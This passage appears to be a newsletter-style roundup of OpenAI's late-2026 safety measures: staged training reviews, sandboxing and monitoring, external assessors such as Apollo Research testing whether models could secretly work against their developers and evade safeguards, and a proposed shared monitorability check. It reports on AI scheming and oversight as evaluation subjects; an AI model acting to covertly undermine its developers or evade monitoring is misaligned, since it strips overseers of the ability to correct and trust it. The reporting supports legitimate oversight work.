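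OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has broader access.

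Outside groups have also begun to check some of the claims behind these safety cases. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Zvi approves of the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

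OpenAI has since proposed that leading developers adopt shared safety checks, starting with a check of how well people can monitor a model. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that the company did not specify the threshold at which the check would apply or what a developer would have to do to pass.
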